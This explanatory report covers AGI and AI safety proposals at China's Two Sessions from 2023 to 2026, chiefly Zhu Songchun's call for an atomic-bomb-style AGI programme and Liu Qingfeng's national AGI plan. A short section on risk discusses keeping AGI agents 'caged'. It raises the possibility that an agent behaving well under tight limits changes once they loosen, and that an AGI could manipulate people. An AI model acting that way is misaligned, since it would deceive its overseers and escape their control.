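# Proposals on AGI and AI safety at China's Two Sessions, 2023 to 2026

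## How the Two Sessions take in and handle proposals

The Two Sessions (两会) are the annual meetings of China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its main political advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Both take place in Beijing in early March and last about a week. People who sit in the NPC are called deputies, and those in the CPPCC are called members. Both bodies include scientists, professors and company founders as well as officials, and all of them may submit written requests to the state. Since 2023, a number of these requests have concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Some were for a national programme to build AGI, while others were for safety standards, rules on deepfakes or a national AI law.

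The English word "proposal" is used for all of these, though they differ greatly. A proposal may have thirty signatures and require a committee of the legislature to report on it, or it may be written by one person and end with a letter from a ministry.

### Who sits in the two bodies

The NPC had 2,878 deputies in March 2026 (China Information News, 2026). It passes laws, approves the budget and the Five-Year Plan, and fills the top state posts, while its much smaller Standing Committee legislates between the March sessions. In practice the full congress ratifies what is put before it. NPC Observer's *FAQs*, on a website run by the legal scholar Changhao Wei, accepts "rubber stamp" as a fair description because the NPC has never voted down a bill, report, budget, plan or nomination on its agenda. Deputies do sometimes get small changes into the documents before them. *March 2025*, an issue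 of the site's newsletter (Changhao Wei, 2025), cites research finding that deputies also speak up for their constituents and bring policymakers information on nonsensitive matters, within limits that the authorities police. Requests for computing power or research money fall well within those limits.

The CPPCC can only advise and has no legislative power. The consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, mentions that people sometimes compare the CPPCC to the British House of Lords, but the Lords can also amend and delay bills.

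NPC deputies are elected, while CPPCC members are invited, according to *代表VS委员* (2021), China Daily's short glossary of Two Sessions vocabulary. The NPC elections are indirect. *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress* (Changhao Wei, 2025) sets out the law on deputies before and after its revision in March 2025. Under that law, the deputies of a local congress nominate candidates for the congress one level up, so a founder needs the backing of a provincial congress and does not face a public vote. Liu Qingfeng, who founded the speech-recognition company iFlytek, is an NPC deputy. The CPPCC invites the smaller political parties, mass organisations and people prominent in their fields. Its members include Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong, who both founded security companies. An invitation is also a mark of official favour, which matters when judging whether a member is really pressing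 the government.

Deputies are expected by law to keep their ordinary jobs while they serve, and their employers go on paying them, so a founder who asks for state support for large models is usually still running a company that sells them. Article 59 of the law on deputies forbids them to use their position to meddle in law enforcement, court cases or public tenders for personal gain, and the 2025 revision added a ban on doing business in disguise. The article doesn't stop a deputy from asking for a policy that would enrich a whole industry, including the deputy's own firm, and it doesn't apply to CPPCC members.

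### Bills, suggestions and CPPCC proposals

NPC deputies can submit bills (议案) and suggestions (建议). A bill is a request for the NPC itself to act, nearly always by passing or amending a law. Under the rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021), it needs the support of a whole delegation, of which there are 35, or of at least thirty deputies. A suggestion needs only one signature and can go to almost any party or state institution, most often a ministry. Deputies can also request a law in a suggestion, as NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) explains, but this does not put the request before the legislature.

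CPPCC members have only one instrument, the CPPCC proposal (提案), which they can submit alone or with others. Zhou Hongyi, as a CPPCC member, therefore could not submit a bill for an AI law. According to China Daily, proposals can also come from a group of members during the session, a party or mass organisation that belongs to the CPPCC, or any of its special committees. An NPC bill is legally binding once the congress adopts it, but a CPPCC proposal is never binding, as China Daily's *议案与提案* (2010) notes.

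| | Bill | Suggestion | CPPCC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | An NPC delegation or a group of deputies | Any NPC deputy | Members, session groups, parties and mass organisations, special committees |
| Signatures | 30, or one delegation | 1 | 1 |
| First recipient | Secretariat of the NPC session | Staff of the NPC Standing Committee | CPPCC Proposals Committee |
| Who studies it | An NPC special committee | Usually a ministry | Usually a ministry |
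| What comes back | A published committee report | A reply to the deputy | A reply to the proposer |
| When | October or December, by custom | Within 3 months of assignment, 6 for hard cases | In nearly all cases before the next March |
| Number in 2025 | 269 | 9,160 | 5,992 |
| Number in March 2026 | 226 | 8,406 | 5,865 |

English-language state media use these terms inconsistently. *Motions prioritize emerging industries* (Cao, 2026) calls the 226 bills of 2026 "motions", while Xinhua's *Lawmakers submit 226 proposals to annual legislative session* (2026) calls them "proposals". The headline of China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025) also uses "proposals" for suggestions. A story about one deputy's "motion" on AI may therefore concern a suggestion. The quickest way to tell is to check the number of sponsors, because a bill needs at least thirty deputies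 or a delegation behind it.

### From March to the reply

Deputies must submit bills by a deadline in the middle of the session, which in 2026 was noon on 8 March. The session's Secretariat reads the bills and advises the Presidium, which presides over the meeting, on whether any should go before the full congress. In the past 45 years the Secretariat has recommended only one deputies' bill for a vote at the same session, a 1993 bill on preparations for the handover of Hong Kong. NPC Observer gives two reasons: the organisers settle the agenda in advance and do not want surprises, and many of the bills are not ready for a vote. The rules encourage deputies to attach a draft text but do not require it, and in 2021 about half of the bills had one. The rest described a problem, argued for a law and listed what it should contain.

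The Secretariat's 2026 report, which People's Daily (2026) printed in full, follows the pattern. The Secretariat found that no bill needed a place on the agenda and divided all 226 among the NPC's special committees. The Financial and Economic Affairs Committee received the most, 61. The Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee, which had dealt with the AI law bills of 2023 and 2024, received 41. The requests again included a law on AI.

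Over the next four to six months, each committee sends the bills to the relevant ministries and party bodies for comment and talks to the sponsors. It then reports to the NPC Standing Committee in October or December. For example, the Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee had 37 bills in 2023 (National People's Congress, 2023). It consulted the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office and the ministries of justice and public security, kept in touch with deputies by telephone, WeChat and visits, and reviewed the bills one by one at a meeting on 18 September. Thirty-two of the bills proposed laws already on the Standing Committee's legislative plans.

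The committee answers in polite stock phrases that signal its position. If a law is under way, it promises to study the bill and use what it can. If a law is not yet on any plan but the committee likes the idea, it recommends adding the law to one in due course, often "when the conditions are ripe", a phrase that also appeared in the answer to the 2023 bill for an AI law. It tends to refuse by calling for more research. *February 2025* (Changhao Wei, 2025) describes such a refusal in a neighbouring field, chips, where Si Fuchun and other deputies had asked for a law in 2024. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, replied that the need for such a law and its feasibility required further debate, and the committee agreed. Wei concluded that no chips law was coming soon. Ministries rarely have to explain themselves like this in a published document,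 and getting them to do so may be the most useful thing a bill achieves in the year after its submission.

Suggestions go through a shorter process. The Deputies Affairs Commission, an office of the Standing Committee, sorts them by subject and assigns each to one or more institutions. *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* (Kong, 2026), by the commission's deputy director, describes the procedure. The suggestions are handed over at a meeting soon after the session. In 2025 the meeting was on 26 March, and 211 organisations received 9,160 suggestions. Recipients have three months from the handover to reply, or six if the matter is broad or difficult, and the law requires them to consult the deputy while handling the suggestion. Leaders of the Standing Committee also choose some "key suggestions", and the special committees supervise how these are handled. *8,406 suggestions from lawmakers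 assigned for handling* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the 2026 handover, to 206 institutions, was again in late March, which made the final replies due in late September.

In December the Standing Committee hears a report on how deputies' suggestions were handled. The 2025 report recorded another 150 suggestions sent in after the session and about 5,100 contacts between the Ministry of Finance and deputies, according to China Daily's *Govt departments work with NPC deputies to promote whole-process people's democracy* (2025).

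The CPPCC's Proposals Committee first decides whether to register a proposal. In 2026 it had received 5,865 by its deadline on the evening of 5 March. It registered 5,005, merged 451 with others and downgraded 409 to informal comments, according to its report in People's Daily (2026). Nine in ten of the registered proposals came from members and the rest from parties, committees and other groups. After the session, the CPPCC passes the proposals to the institutions responsible. Every proposal must receive a reply, whether or not it is adopted (CGTN, 2025). The annual reports give no deadline for replies, but they show that 99.9 per cent of the 5,061 proposals registered in the year from March 2025 had received one by the following session. The CPPCC also issues certificates to members whose proposals have received a reply.

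Most suggestions and CPPCC proposals go to departments under the State Council, China's cabinet, which handled 95.7 per cent of suggestions and 96.5 per cent of proposals in 2023, according to People's Daily (2024). For an AI founder, the choice between the NPC and the CPPCC therefore matters less than it may seem, unless thirty deputies are willing to sign. A reply rate close to 100 per cent only shows that departments respond, and Kong acknowledges this in warning against "replies that stay on paper". Some research examines whether submissions change policy.

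### Fewer bills, more filtering

Deputies submitted an average of 465 bills a year between 2013 and 2022. In 2024 they submitted 298, all but four of which were requests for legislation. The total fell in both 2025 and 2026. The 226 bills submitted in 2026 were the fewest in at least two decades, according to Changhao Wei (2026).

Deputies probably still have ideas for proposals. Changhao Wei's *May 2025* (2025) reviews the Standing Committee's annual work plans and finds that the committee has been adding checks before submission since 2020. Government bodies brief deputies on their priorities and recommend topics, and delegations vet drafts for quality and for political and legal soundness. Suggestions are formally subject to the same checks, yet their number had been rising for several terms when Wei wrote, perhaps because a document with one signature is harder to stop before submission.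 Their number fell by about 8 per cent in 2026, which is too little to call a trend.

This filtering affects what AI proposals can show about the thinking of China's elite. A bill that gets through has probably met no strong objection from the ministry concerned, so it is a weak sign of official tolerance. But a shortage of bills on a topic such as loss of human control over AI would not prove that no deputy worries about it.

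Neither body publishes a count of submissions on AI, so the total is unknown. The CPPCC's report on 2025 mentions proposals on integrating AI with industry as part of a group of more than 2,500 proposals on the economy. The NPC's summary of the 2026 suggestions lists the digital economy among the frequent themes. An outsider could make a rough tally only for bills, using the list of titles that the Standing Committee releases in the spring.

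### What outsiders can read

That list gives each bill's title, its lead sponsor and the number of sponsors. The bills themselves are not made public, but the committee report at the end of the year summarizes each in a few lines. The NPC often posts incomplete versions of these reports before printing them in full in its gazette. Suggestions are usually no easier to obtain, although some ministries post their replies online, and a reply normally restates the request. The CPPCC is a little more open. In 2025 it registered 5,061 proposals and published extracts from more than 2,000.

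Most of what is known about the AI proposals therefore comes from the proposers, through interviews and summaries that their companies give to reporters. Yu's *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, relies on Chinese media coverage for this reason. It includes the case of Cao Peng, a CPPCC member who chairs the technology committee of the online retailer JD.com. Cao recommended that the government encourage the use of Chinese-made graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. In an interview about the idea, he held up JD.com as the example to follow and said that 90 per cent of its applications could run stably on domestic infrastructure. Readers cannot tell from the interview whether that figure was in the proposal or was advertising.

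Press coverage also favours famous people. Several newspapers report a well-known founder's views on AGI before the session opens, while a provincial engineer's suggestion on the same subject may leave no public record. Claims about what "delegates" think of AI are therefore based on the few dozen whom reporters chose to call, and on the parts of each proposal that its sponsor wanted published. Press reports are reasonably good evidence that a person publicly asked for something, but much weaker evidence of what else the proposal contained, how carefully it was argued, or how common the view was in either body.

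### Two terms that English splits

通用人工智能 is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but 通用 can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", and people use the phrase both for large models already on the market and for a future machine. In 2024 Liu Qingfeng told a Chinese newspaper that AGI was "the focal point of global technological competition", in Yu's translation. This suggests a race towards something nobody had yet built, whereas if the term were translated as "general-purpose AI", the remark would be about rivalry between commercial models. Liu went on to discuss that rivalry, describing how many months iFlytek's model needed to catch up with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Elsewhere in the same article, Yu uses "general artificial intelligence" in a passage where Zhou Hongyi categorises the technology's risks, most of which concern present-day large models. Some Chinese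 speakers add the English letters AGI, which makes clear which term they mean but not always what they mean by it.

The other term is 安全, which covers both "safety" and "security". If "developers must carry out a 安全 assessment of their models" is translated with "safety", an English reader is likely to picture tests for dangerous abilities or loss of control. The assessment that Chinese rules required in 2024 mostly covered other risks, so "security" is a better translation, and "content control" would be closer still. According to AI Safety in China, the technical standard for the assessment, which appeared days before that year's Two Sessions, required providers to check samples of their training data and put at least 1,000 questions to the model. The risks it listed included discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values".

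Yet "security" would be the wrong translation of 安全 in a statement that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, made the following week, on 7 March 2024. He named 安全 as one of three things that AI development must ensure, and explained it as human control, systems that people can interpret and predict, and risk assessment. The newsletter noted that several proposals on AI and 安全 at the same meetings dealt with cybersecurity or information security. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether a founder fears that people will lose control of AI or sells cybersecurity products, and at least one founder at the Two Sessions arguably did both.

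## Zhu Songchun's 2023 proposal for an AGI programme like the atomic bomb project

On 4 March 2023, as a new CPPCC opened its first session, Zhu Songchun proposed that China give AGI the same status as Two Bombs, One Satellite (两弹一星), the programme that produced its nuclear bombs, missiles and first satellite between the 1950s and the 1970s. Zhu, a CPPCC member, is a computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He cited ChatGPT, released three months earlier, as a reason for urgency, although he thought that language models like the one behind it would never become AGI.

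### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu, who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu, received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996 under David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician. He worked at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and made his name in computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. Peking University's announcement *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* (2021) credits him with three Marr Prizes, the top award in that field. At UCLA he twice led projects under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which the US Defense Department funds.

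He also helped to start the kind of AI he now criticises. In 2005 he created a large dataset of labelled images, the world's first according to a March 2025 article in *Science*. BIGAI reprints the article in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*. BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute sponsored the article, so it is best read as Zhu's own account.

In September 2020, after 28 years in the United States, Zhu moved back to China full time. SCMP's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* reported that he would lead Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and help the authorities set up a new institute. This became BIGAI, a non-profit backed by the Beijing city government and the ministries of science and education. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered it the only Chinese AI lab that openly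 made AGI its sole mission. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, it had room for 1,000 staff and had hired about 30 leading scientists with degrees from American and British research universities. In 2021, Zhu also started special undergraduate classes in AGI at Peking and Tsinghua universities.

By the time Zhu took his CPPCC seat, he already had a state-backed institute and a supply of the country's best students, so he was asking the government to expand work it already supported.

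### The request and his reasons

ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* translates a Chinese press account of the proposal. Zhu called AGI the strategic high ground of scientific competition for the next ten to twenty years, with an influence "equivalent to the 'atomic bomb' in the field of information technology". He expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", roughly the contest between states over what people believe. He said that if China built a truly general intelligence first, it would hold the "ace in the hole" of international competition.

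Zhu wanted the central government to plan and establish clusters of AGI research, AGI companies and investment funds, all under domestic control and covering the whole chain of development. The press account includes no budget, timetable or lead agency. "Cluster" is a common term in Chinese industrial planning, and creating clusters is much less drastic than the comparison with the atomic bomb project would suggest.

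Zhu said that six months earlier many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable, but ChatGPT had now made the public feel that it was close. He also pointed to American spending. Microsoft had reportedly put more than $3 billion into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was going to add $10 billion. The US had also spent more than $2 billion on AGI research in university laboratories in recent years. Zhu warned that the gap between China and the US might keep widening and said he hoped to get his country's attention.

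The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The $2 billion comes from an unnamed "credible public document", and the total would depend heavily on what counts as AGI research. Microsoft's investment was real, but it went to a company that was scaling up language models, an approach that, by Zhu's own theory, did not lead to AGI. It was therefore hardly evidence that the Americans were about to get there. It did show that they were willing to spend, which was probably more persuasive to officials who had just seen ChatGPT.

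It is also not quite clear what Zhu wanted to be given the new rank. In the press account, it is AGI development in general. CSET reports that Zhu had described his own AGI project to high-level state bodies as equal in importance to Two Bombs, One Satellite. The difference would matter to a ministry dividing up a budget, though a scientist who believes his institute has the right approach may not see much of one.

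### Crows, parrots and a virtual child

In a January 2025 interview with Zhu (Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*), CSET's translators rendered the ambiguous Chinese term as "general-purpose AI". They explain that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. This may be right for most writers, but it fits Zhu badly because he wants to reproduce human cognition. His institute's logo also builds the Chinese character for "general" out of the letters A, G and I.

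In the interview, Zhu gives AGI three defining features. It can complete an unlimited range of tasks rather than a fixed list. It finds tasks for itself, which he explains with a Chinese expression for a person who sees what needs doing without being told. It also makes decisions based on its own values, whereas present systems depend passively on data. His favourite illustration, from an article he published in 2017, contrasts a parrot, which can repeat a great many words, with a crow, which can pursue its own goals in the real world.

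Zhu thinks language models are parrots. He told Tencent's technology news service in July 2026 that they mainly process statistical relations within sequences of language, and that fluent text doesn't prove any understanding of causes, physical objects or other people's intentions. In the same interview (晓静, 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*), he rejected the idea that adding more data, parameters and computing power is enough to reach AGI. He said that a student who gets a large pile of exam papers in advance does not become generally able. His reason is that different animals have different cognitive architectures, and no amount of training takes an animal beyond what its architecture allows. In early 2024 he compared large models to climbing Everest and AGI to going to the Moon, since a climber can keep getting higher without getting meaningfully closer to the Moon.

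The large AI companies disagree. 晓静 notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still investing heavily in large models and see plenty of room for better architectures and reasoning. Leading Chinese firms tend to accept that large models may not be the end point but regard them as the most efficient tool available. Zhu's animal comparison does not settle the disagreement, because nobody has shown the limits of the present architecture, and engineers can change it in ways that evolution can't change a living crow. Zhu concedes that large models have improved at conversation, writing and using tools, but says their usefulness is separate from whether they lead to AGI.

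Researchers can test for the first of Zhu's features by giving a system increasingly varied tasks, and large models have improved greatly on that measure since 2023. The third is harder to test because it concerns what lies behind the behaviour. Even if a language model did everything a person does at a desk, Zhu could still deny that it was AGI because its goals came from outside. This makes his position hard to refute, and it also means that his AGI is partly different from the AGI that American companies say they are building.

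Zhu calls his alternative "small data, big tasks". Researchers place an agent in a simulated world, give it many kinds of task and try to build in the common sense that lets people learn from a few examples, rather than training a model on enormous amounts of text. He describes the agent using three components: C, its cognitive architecture; U, a set of functions for its abilities and its understanding of the world; and V, a set of functions for what it values. Each agent is a point in the mathematical space defined by these components, and learning moves it through that space. Zhu links V to the "heart" of Chinese philosophy, and his slogan for the overall project is "giving machines a heart" (为机器立心).

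BIGAI showed its first result, a virtual girl called Tong Tong (通通), in Beijing in late January 2024. She lives in a simulated environment and was then supposed to resemble a child of three or four. The institute designed the Tong test to measure her. The test borrows from developmental tests for infants, has five levels, and covers vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. In one situation, a baby sits on the floor crying, and the agent's response should reveal something about its common sense, its understanding of social situations and its values.

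By June 2026 Zhu was saying that Tong Tong, after three versions, had reached the level of a child of five or six (*朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩*, 2026). Taken at face value, the ages imply two years' growth in about two and a half years. But the same institute, BIGAI, wrote the theory, built Tong Tong and designed the test. The result shows that Tong Tong does well at what BIGAI thinks intelligence consists of, but it is not much evidence that the approach will produce adult-level intelligence.

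### What the programme would have paid for

If officials had let Zhu run such a programme, the money would presumably have gone to simulated worlds, cognitive architectures, robots, tests and training doctoral students, and very large computing centres would have mattered less. He told Tencent that China needs its own chips, but that buying them in bulk and building computing centres without a proper use for them can waste resources.

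The reported proposal would not have guaranteed this. A request for AGI clusters leaves open how to reach AGI, and in spring 2023 most people a ministry might have consulted were excited about large models. The AGI measures that Beijing's city government issued that May give some idea of the likely result. According to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), they provided for pooled computing power, open training datasets and research on large-model algorithms. They also supported "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, which is where BIGAI would fit. A similar national programme could have mostly funded Zhu's competitors.

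Zhu's institute, BIGAI, still had a lot to gain, because a national programme that followed his model for organising research would have put it at the centre. The brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (BIGAI, 2026) sets out this model under the heading of a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), a term for the state mobilising laboratories, universities and firms towards one goal. University professors do the original research, an institute outside the universities combines the results into working AGI systems, and joint laboratories with companies deal with applications. The brochure gives BIGAI as its example of such an institute.

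BIGAI received some support of this kind in 2023. The science ministry approved a national key laboratory for AGI, which BIGAI runs with Peking University and Zhu directs. The education ministry supported a joint doctoral programme between BIGAI and leading universities. There is no sign that the proposal caused either decision, and planning for the laboratory may well have begun before March.

By 2026 the institute was also promoting a group of companies in its brochure. They included DMAI (暗物智能), which had raised more than 1 billion yuan; a humanoid-robot software maker valued at 1.5 billion yuan before its latest investment; and a firm designing a chip specifically for AGI. Together with the laboratory and the doctoral programme, these companies look rather like a small version of the clusters that Zhu had asked the state to build.

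Zhu also believed in what he was proposing. He was arguing for crow-like machines in 2017, three years before BIGAI existed, and he gave up an established career in California to work on them. His interests and his convictions both favoured the proposal, and an official reading it would have had no way to tell them apart.

### How well the comparison with the bomb holds up

The "two bombs" are nuclear bombs and missiles, since the Chinese word 弹 covers both. China's leaders decided in January 1955 to develop nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union supplied equipment and advice until it withdrew its experts in 1960. From late 1962, a special committee under the premier, Zhou Enlai, coordinated the work across ministries, research institutes and the army. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. Chinese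 schoolchildren learn this as a story of scientists who gave up comfort and fame to make a poor country safe. One of its heroes is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left California for China in 1955. Many CPPCC members would have noticed the parallel with Zhu, a computer scientist who left California in 2020.

The comparison is a matter of opinion as a statement about importance, but it has problems as a guide to method. The weapons scientists knew that an atomic bomb was possible because other countries had already built one, and they knew that a successful device would explode. AGI has no agreed definition, and Zhu has had to write his own test for it. He also doesn't believe that ChatGPT proved AGI possible, so he can't argue that it did for AGI in 2023 what Hiroshima had done for the bomb.

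The state also ordered and paid for the bomb and was its only possible user, so no one had to worry about market demand, and a committee could choose between competing designs. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and companies pay for much of the most expensive research. Zhu does have some things to sell to the state, such as BIGAI's "large social simulator", which models a real city district with data on about a million people. He says that officials have used it for traffic and evacuation planning. But most of what he promises, such as help for the elderly at home, would have to find buyers on the open market. 晓静 observes that Tong Tong has yet to become a working business, and asks whether Zhu's approach is far-sighted or just an academic bet.

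The bomb project also differed from AI research in its secrecy. Some of the weapons scientists disappeared from public life for decades, and one of the most senior, Wang Ganchang, worked under a false name for 17 years. AI researchers publish papers, release models for anyone to download and move to employers in other countries. BIGAI has depended on this openness. It recruited people trained in the US and Britain, whom a secret programme would have had trouble hiring, and it advertises its work on television and in *Science*.

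The comparison supports Zhu's case better when it comes to patience. The bomb took almost ten years, and no private investor would have funded it. Zhu complained in 2026 that investors only want projects they can package and sell quickly, while original research that needs five or ten years goes without support. If he is right that AGI requires a new theory of cognition, the market probably won't pay for it, and a state programme is an obvious remedy. But a state looking for a theory ought to fund several rival groups and expect most of them to fail, which would make the programme more like a science foundation than a weapons project. Zhu himself said in January 2025 that there is no single path to AGI and that innovation should not be confined to one approach.

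The history of the atomic bomb also counts against his claim that China must be first. China was the fifth country to test one, 19 years after the United States, and still got the deterrent it wanted. AGI would be different only if the first country to build it gained an advantage that latecomers could not remove by catching up. Some people believe this, and Zhu's phrase "ace in the hole" implies it, but the reported proposal contains no argument for it.

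The comparison remained attractive all the same, and Zhang Yunquan, a supercomputing researcher and CPPCC member, used it again in 2024.

### Later remarks and proposals

A year after the proposal, Zhu no longer made the atomic bomb comparison in public. On 10 March 2024 he spoke at the "Members' Corridor", an official press event at which selected CPPCC members answer questions in the Great Hall of the People. He said AGI was a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's slogan for growth that comes from advanced technology. CCTV News reported his example, that Tong Tong would one day bring his generation tea, tidy their rooms and keep them company in old age. Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024) describes Tong Tong as a "humanoid robot", but she existed only on a screen.

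Zhu still spoke of global technological competition and called AGI its 制高点, literally a commanding height. CGTN (2024) uses that translation, while China Daily's *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) has "a key battlefield", which sounds much more warlike than the Chinese. This time Zhu said that talent would decide the contest, and he pointed to the AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua and to the eight further universities that had joined BIGAI's doctoral programme.

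His next known proposal was also about talent. *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* (Yao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) reports that he planned to ask for support for AI specialists in March 2025. He explained that universities had rushed to open AI institutes and then could not find deans or enough qualified teachers. This request was much smaller than the one in 2023 and more practical, because a ministry could act on it without first deciding what AGI is. It also suited an institute that trains AI specialists.

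It is unclear what, if anything, he submitted in March 2026. His view of the race with the United States had changed by then. In the January 2025 interview, he argued that an American "narrative" exaggerated the importance of data, computing power and chips, which discouraged other countries and drew their capital to the US. He went further in a July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He called the "AGI race" a story that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington used to pull in the world's money, and described an American "AI Manhattan Project" as an attempt to turn AGI into a weapon in the rivalry with China.

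Zhu cited American spending in 2023 as evidence that China needed its own programme on the scale of the atomic bomb project, but by 2026 he saw it as evidence of a bubble. His opinion of language models had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that alarm over American spending had already led China to invest, or had led it to fund the wrong people. Much of the Chinese money had gone into large models, and Zhu dismissed the resulting "battle of the hundred models" as mostly imitation. He continued to call for domestic control. In Shanghai he cited a US order of June 2026 which, by his account, made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and he concluded that a country needs its own hardware and software at every level.

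### What he has said about risk

In the press account of the 2023 proposal, the main danger of AGI is that someone else might get it first. The account does not mention the risk of an AGI escaping human control, although Zhu's design seems to raise it. Unlike an atomic bomb, which has no goals, the machine he wants to build would have its own values and decide for itself what to do.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, asked Zhu on a conference panel how people could keep AGI agents in check. The exchange took place outside the Two Sessions, probably later in 2023. Zhu replied that developers should start with the agent in a "cage", with narrow limits on its abilities and values, and loosen those limits gradually as the agent proved safe. He compared this to self-driving cars, which began on particular roads. He added that people would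 control an agent better if its cognitive architecture were explicit enough for them to understand.

The second half of the answer is stronger. If researchers really could read an agent's values from its V functions, they would have something that developers of large language models badly want. The cage is less reassuring because it assumes that an agent that behaves well under tight limits will also behave well under loose ones. An agent with wider abilities may find options it never had in the cage, unlike a car, which stays the same on a new road.

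At the 2024 press event he mentioned safety only in his closing sentence, where he hoped for a path suited to China's conditions that would let AGI develop safely and benefit mankind. The sponsored article of March 2025 addresses safety more directly. It accepts that a human-like AGI might act against humanity's interests, since not all humans are benevolent, and suggests that an AGI able to understand other minds could learn to treat others as it would wish to be treated. The same ability would also help an AGI manipulate people, so this approach would depend entirely on getting its values right.

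BIGAI has since taken up safety work and hosts a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and standards. The laboratory works on modelling values, aligning model outputs with human views and regulating robot behaviour. In 2024 it took part in a cybersecurity exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, with a tool that attacks large models to find their weaknesses. However, Zhu does not ask for safeguards on AGI in any of his reported CPPCC proposals.

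In 2026 he talked more about what AI would do to society. In his June speech he listed the replacement of factory and office workers, a job market in which a few winners take most of the rewards, and widespread anxiety about being left behind. In Shanghai he said public opinion was swinging between two extremes, the fear that AI could wipe out humanity and the belief that it can do anything.

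## The 2024 calls for a national AGI plan and a state-coordinated model

Liu Qingfeng, the NPC deputy who founded iFlytek, also asked for state support for AI in March 2023, though his proposal was less ambitious than Zhu Songchun's. Liu thought that large language models were the right approach and that China was behind, so he asked for the resources to catch up, mainly computing power and data. In 2024 he combined these requests into a proposal for a national AGI plan. At the same session, Zhang Yunquan, a supercomputing researcher in the CPPCC, asked the state to form teams and concentrate the country's scattered computing power on a Chinese foundation model, a large general model that others can build on.

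### Liu's requests in 2023

Liu was submitting suggestions on AI before ChatGPT existed. China Daily (2022) reported that he brought eight to the 2022 session, on AI in education, health care and care for the elderly, including greater use of new teaching devices in schools and companion robots for old people.

By March 2023 Liu was focusing on "cognitive intelligence large models". In China Daily's *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (2023), he said that Chinese models were still well behind ChatGPT and that catching up would take continuous work and heavy investment. According to ChinaTalk's more detailed translation of his requests, he wanted a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train models, and a national data platform with legal arrangements for sharing its data. He wanted leading companies to head joint research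 with universities. He also wanted industrial funds to try investment agreements like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, which he thought gave founders and key engineers more incentive to work for the long term.

His other request was that large models run on Chinese storage, processors and operating systems. He argued that China could decide the future of its own models only if it built them on domestic technology. iFlytek had a particular reason to favor domestic hardware. In October 2019 the US government put the company on its Entity List over its part in surveillance in Xinjiang, restricting its access to American technology. A preference for domestic hardware would therefore hurt iFlytek less than competitors that could still buy some of Nvidia's chips. The company was also developing its own model, Spark Cognitive Model, which it launched in May 2023, two months after Liu asked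 the state to support cognitive large models.

### A successor to the 2017 plan

China already had a national AI plan, the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council published in July 2017. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, treats it as the main statement of Chinese AI strategy. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. A deputy from China Mobile told China Securities Journal (2026) that the core industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If both figures cover the same things, China met the 1 trillion yuan target five years early.

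But the drafters wrote the 2017 plan before anyone knew how capable large language models would become, and language processing was only one of its many topics, alongside swarm intelligence, autonomous vehicles and human-machine hybrids. Liu argued in March 2024 that generative AI had raised the level of competition, that China lagged behind the United States in key respects and that the country needed a further plan "on the basis of the 2017 AI plan" (China Daily, *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country*, 2024). Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reports that he criticised shortcomings in the 2017 plan itself. This is probably an error in the English, since the Chinese account refers to weak points in China's development of AGI, and a deputy would have little reason to criticise the State Council in public. The same article calls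 his submission a "motion", but no report mentions any co-sponsors, so it was almost certainly a suggestion.

The fullest version of Liu's proposal is in China Trade News (2024). He named seven subjects for the plan: computing under Chinese control, data sharing, evaluation standards, basic research, talent, law, and ethics. He then listed measures the state could start on while it drafted the plan. Global Times counted nine, from a document iFlytek had sent it.

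Under Liu's proposal, most of the money would go to general large models, which he called the "main battlefield". He asked for special state projects to support computing, data and algorithms for five years. Local governments would fund computing infrastructure with special bonds, which are issued for particular public projects. State-owned companies would favour domestic models, and in sensitive and strategic fields they could use only models under Chinese control. A separate programme under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure and trade policy, would develop multilingual models and take them to partner countries. The reports give no total cost.

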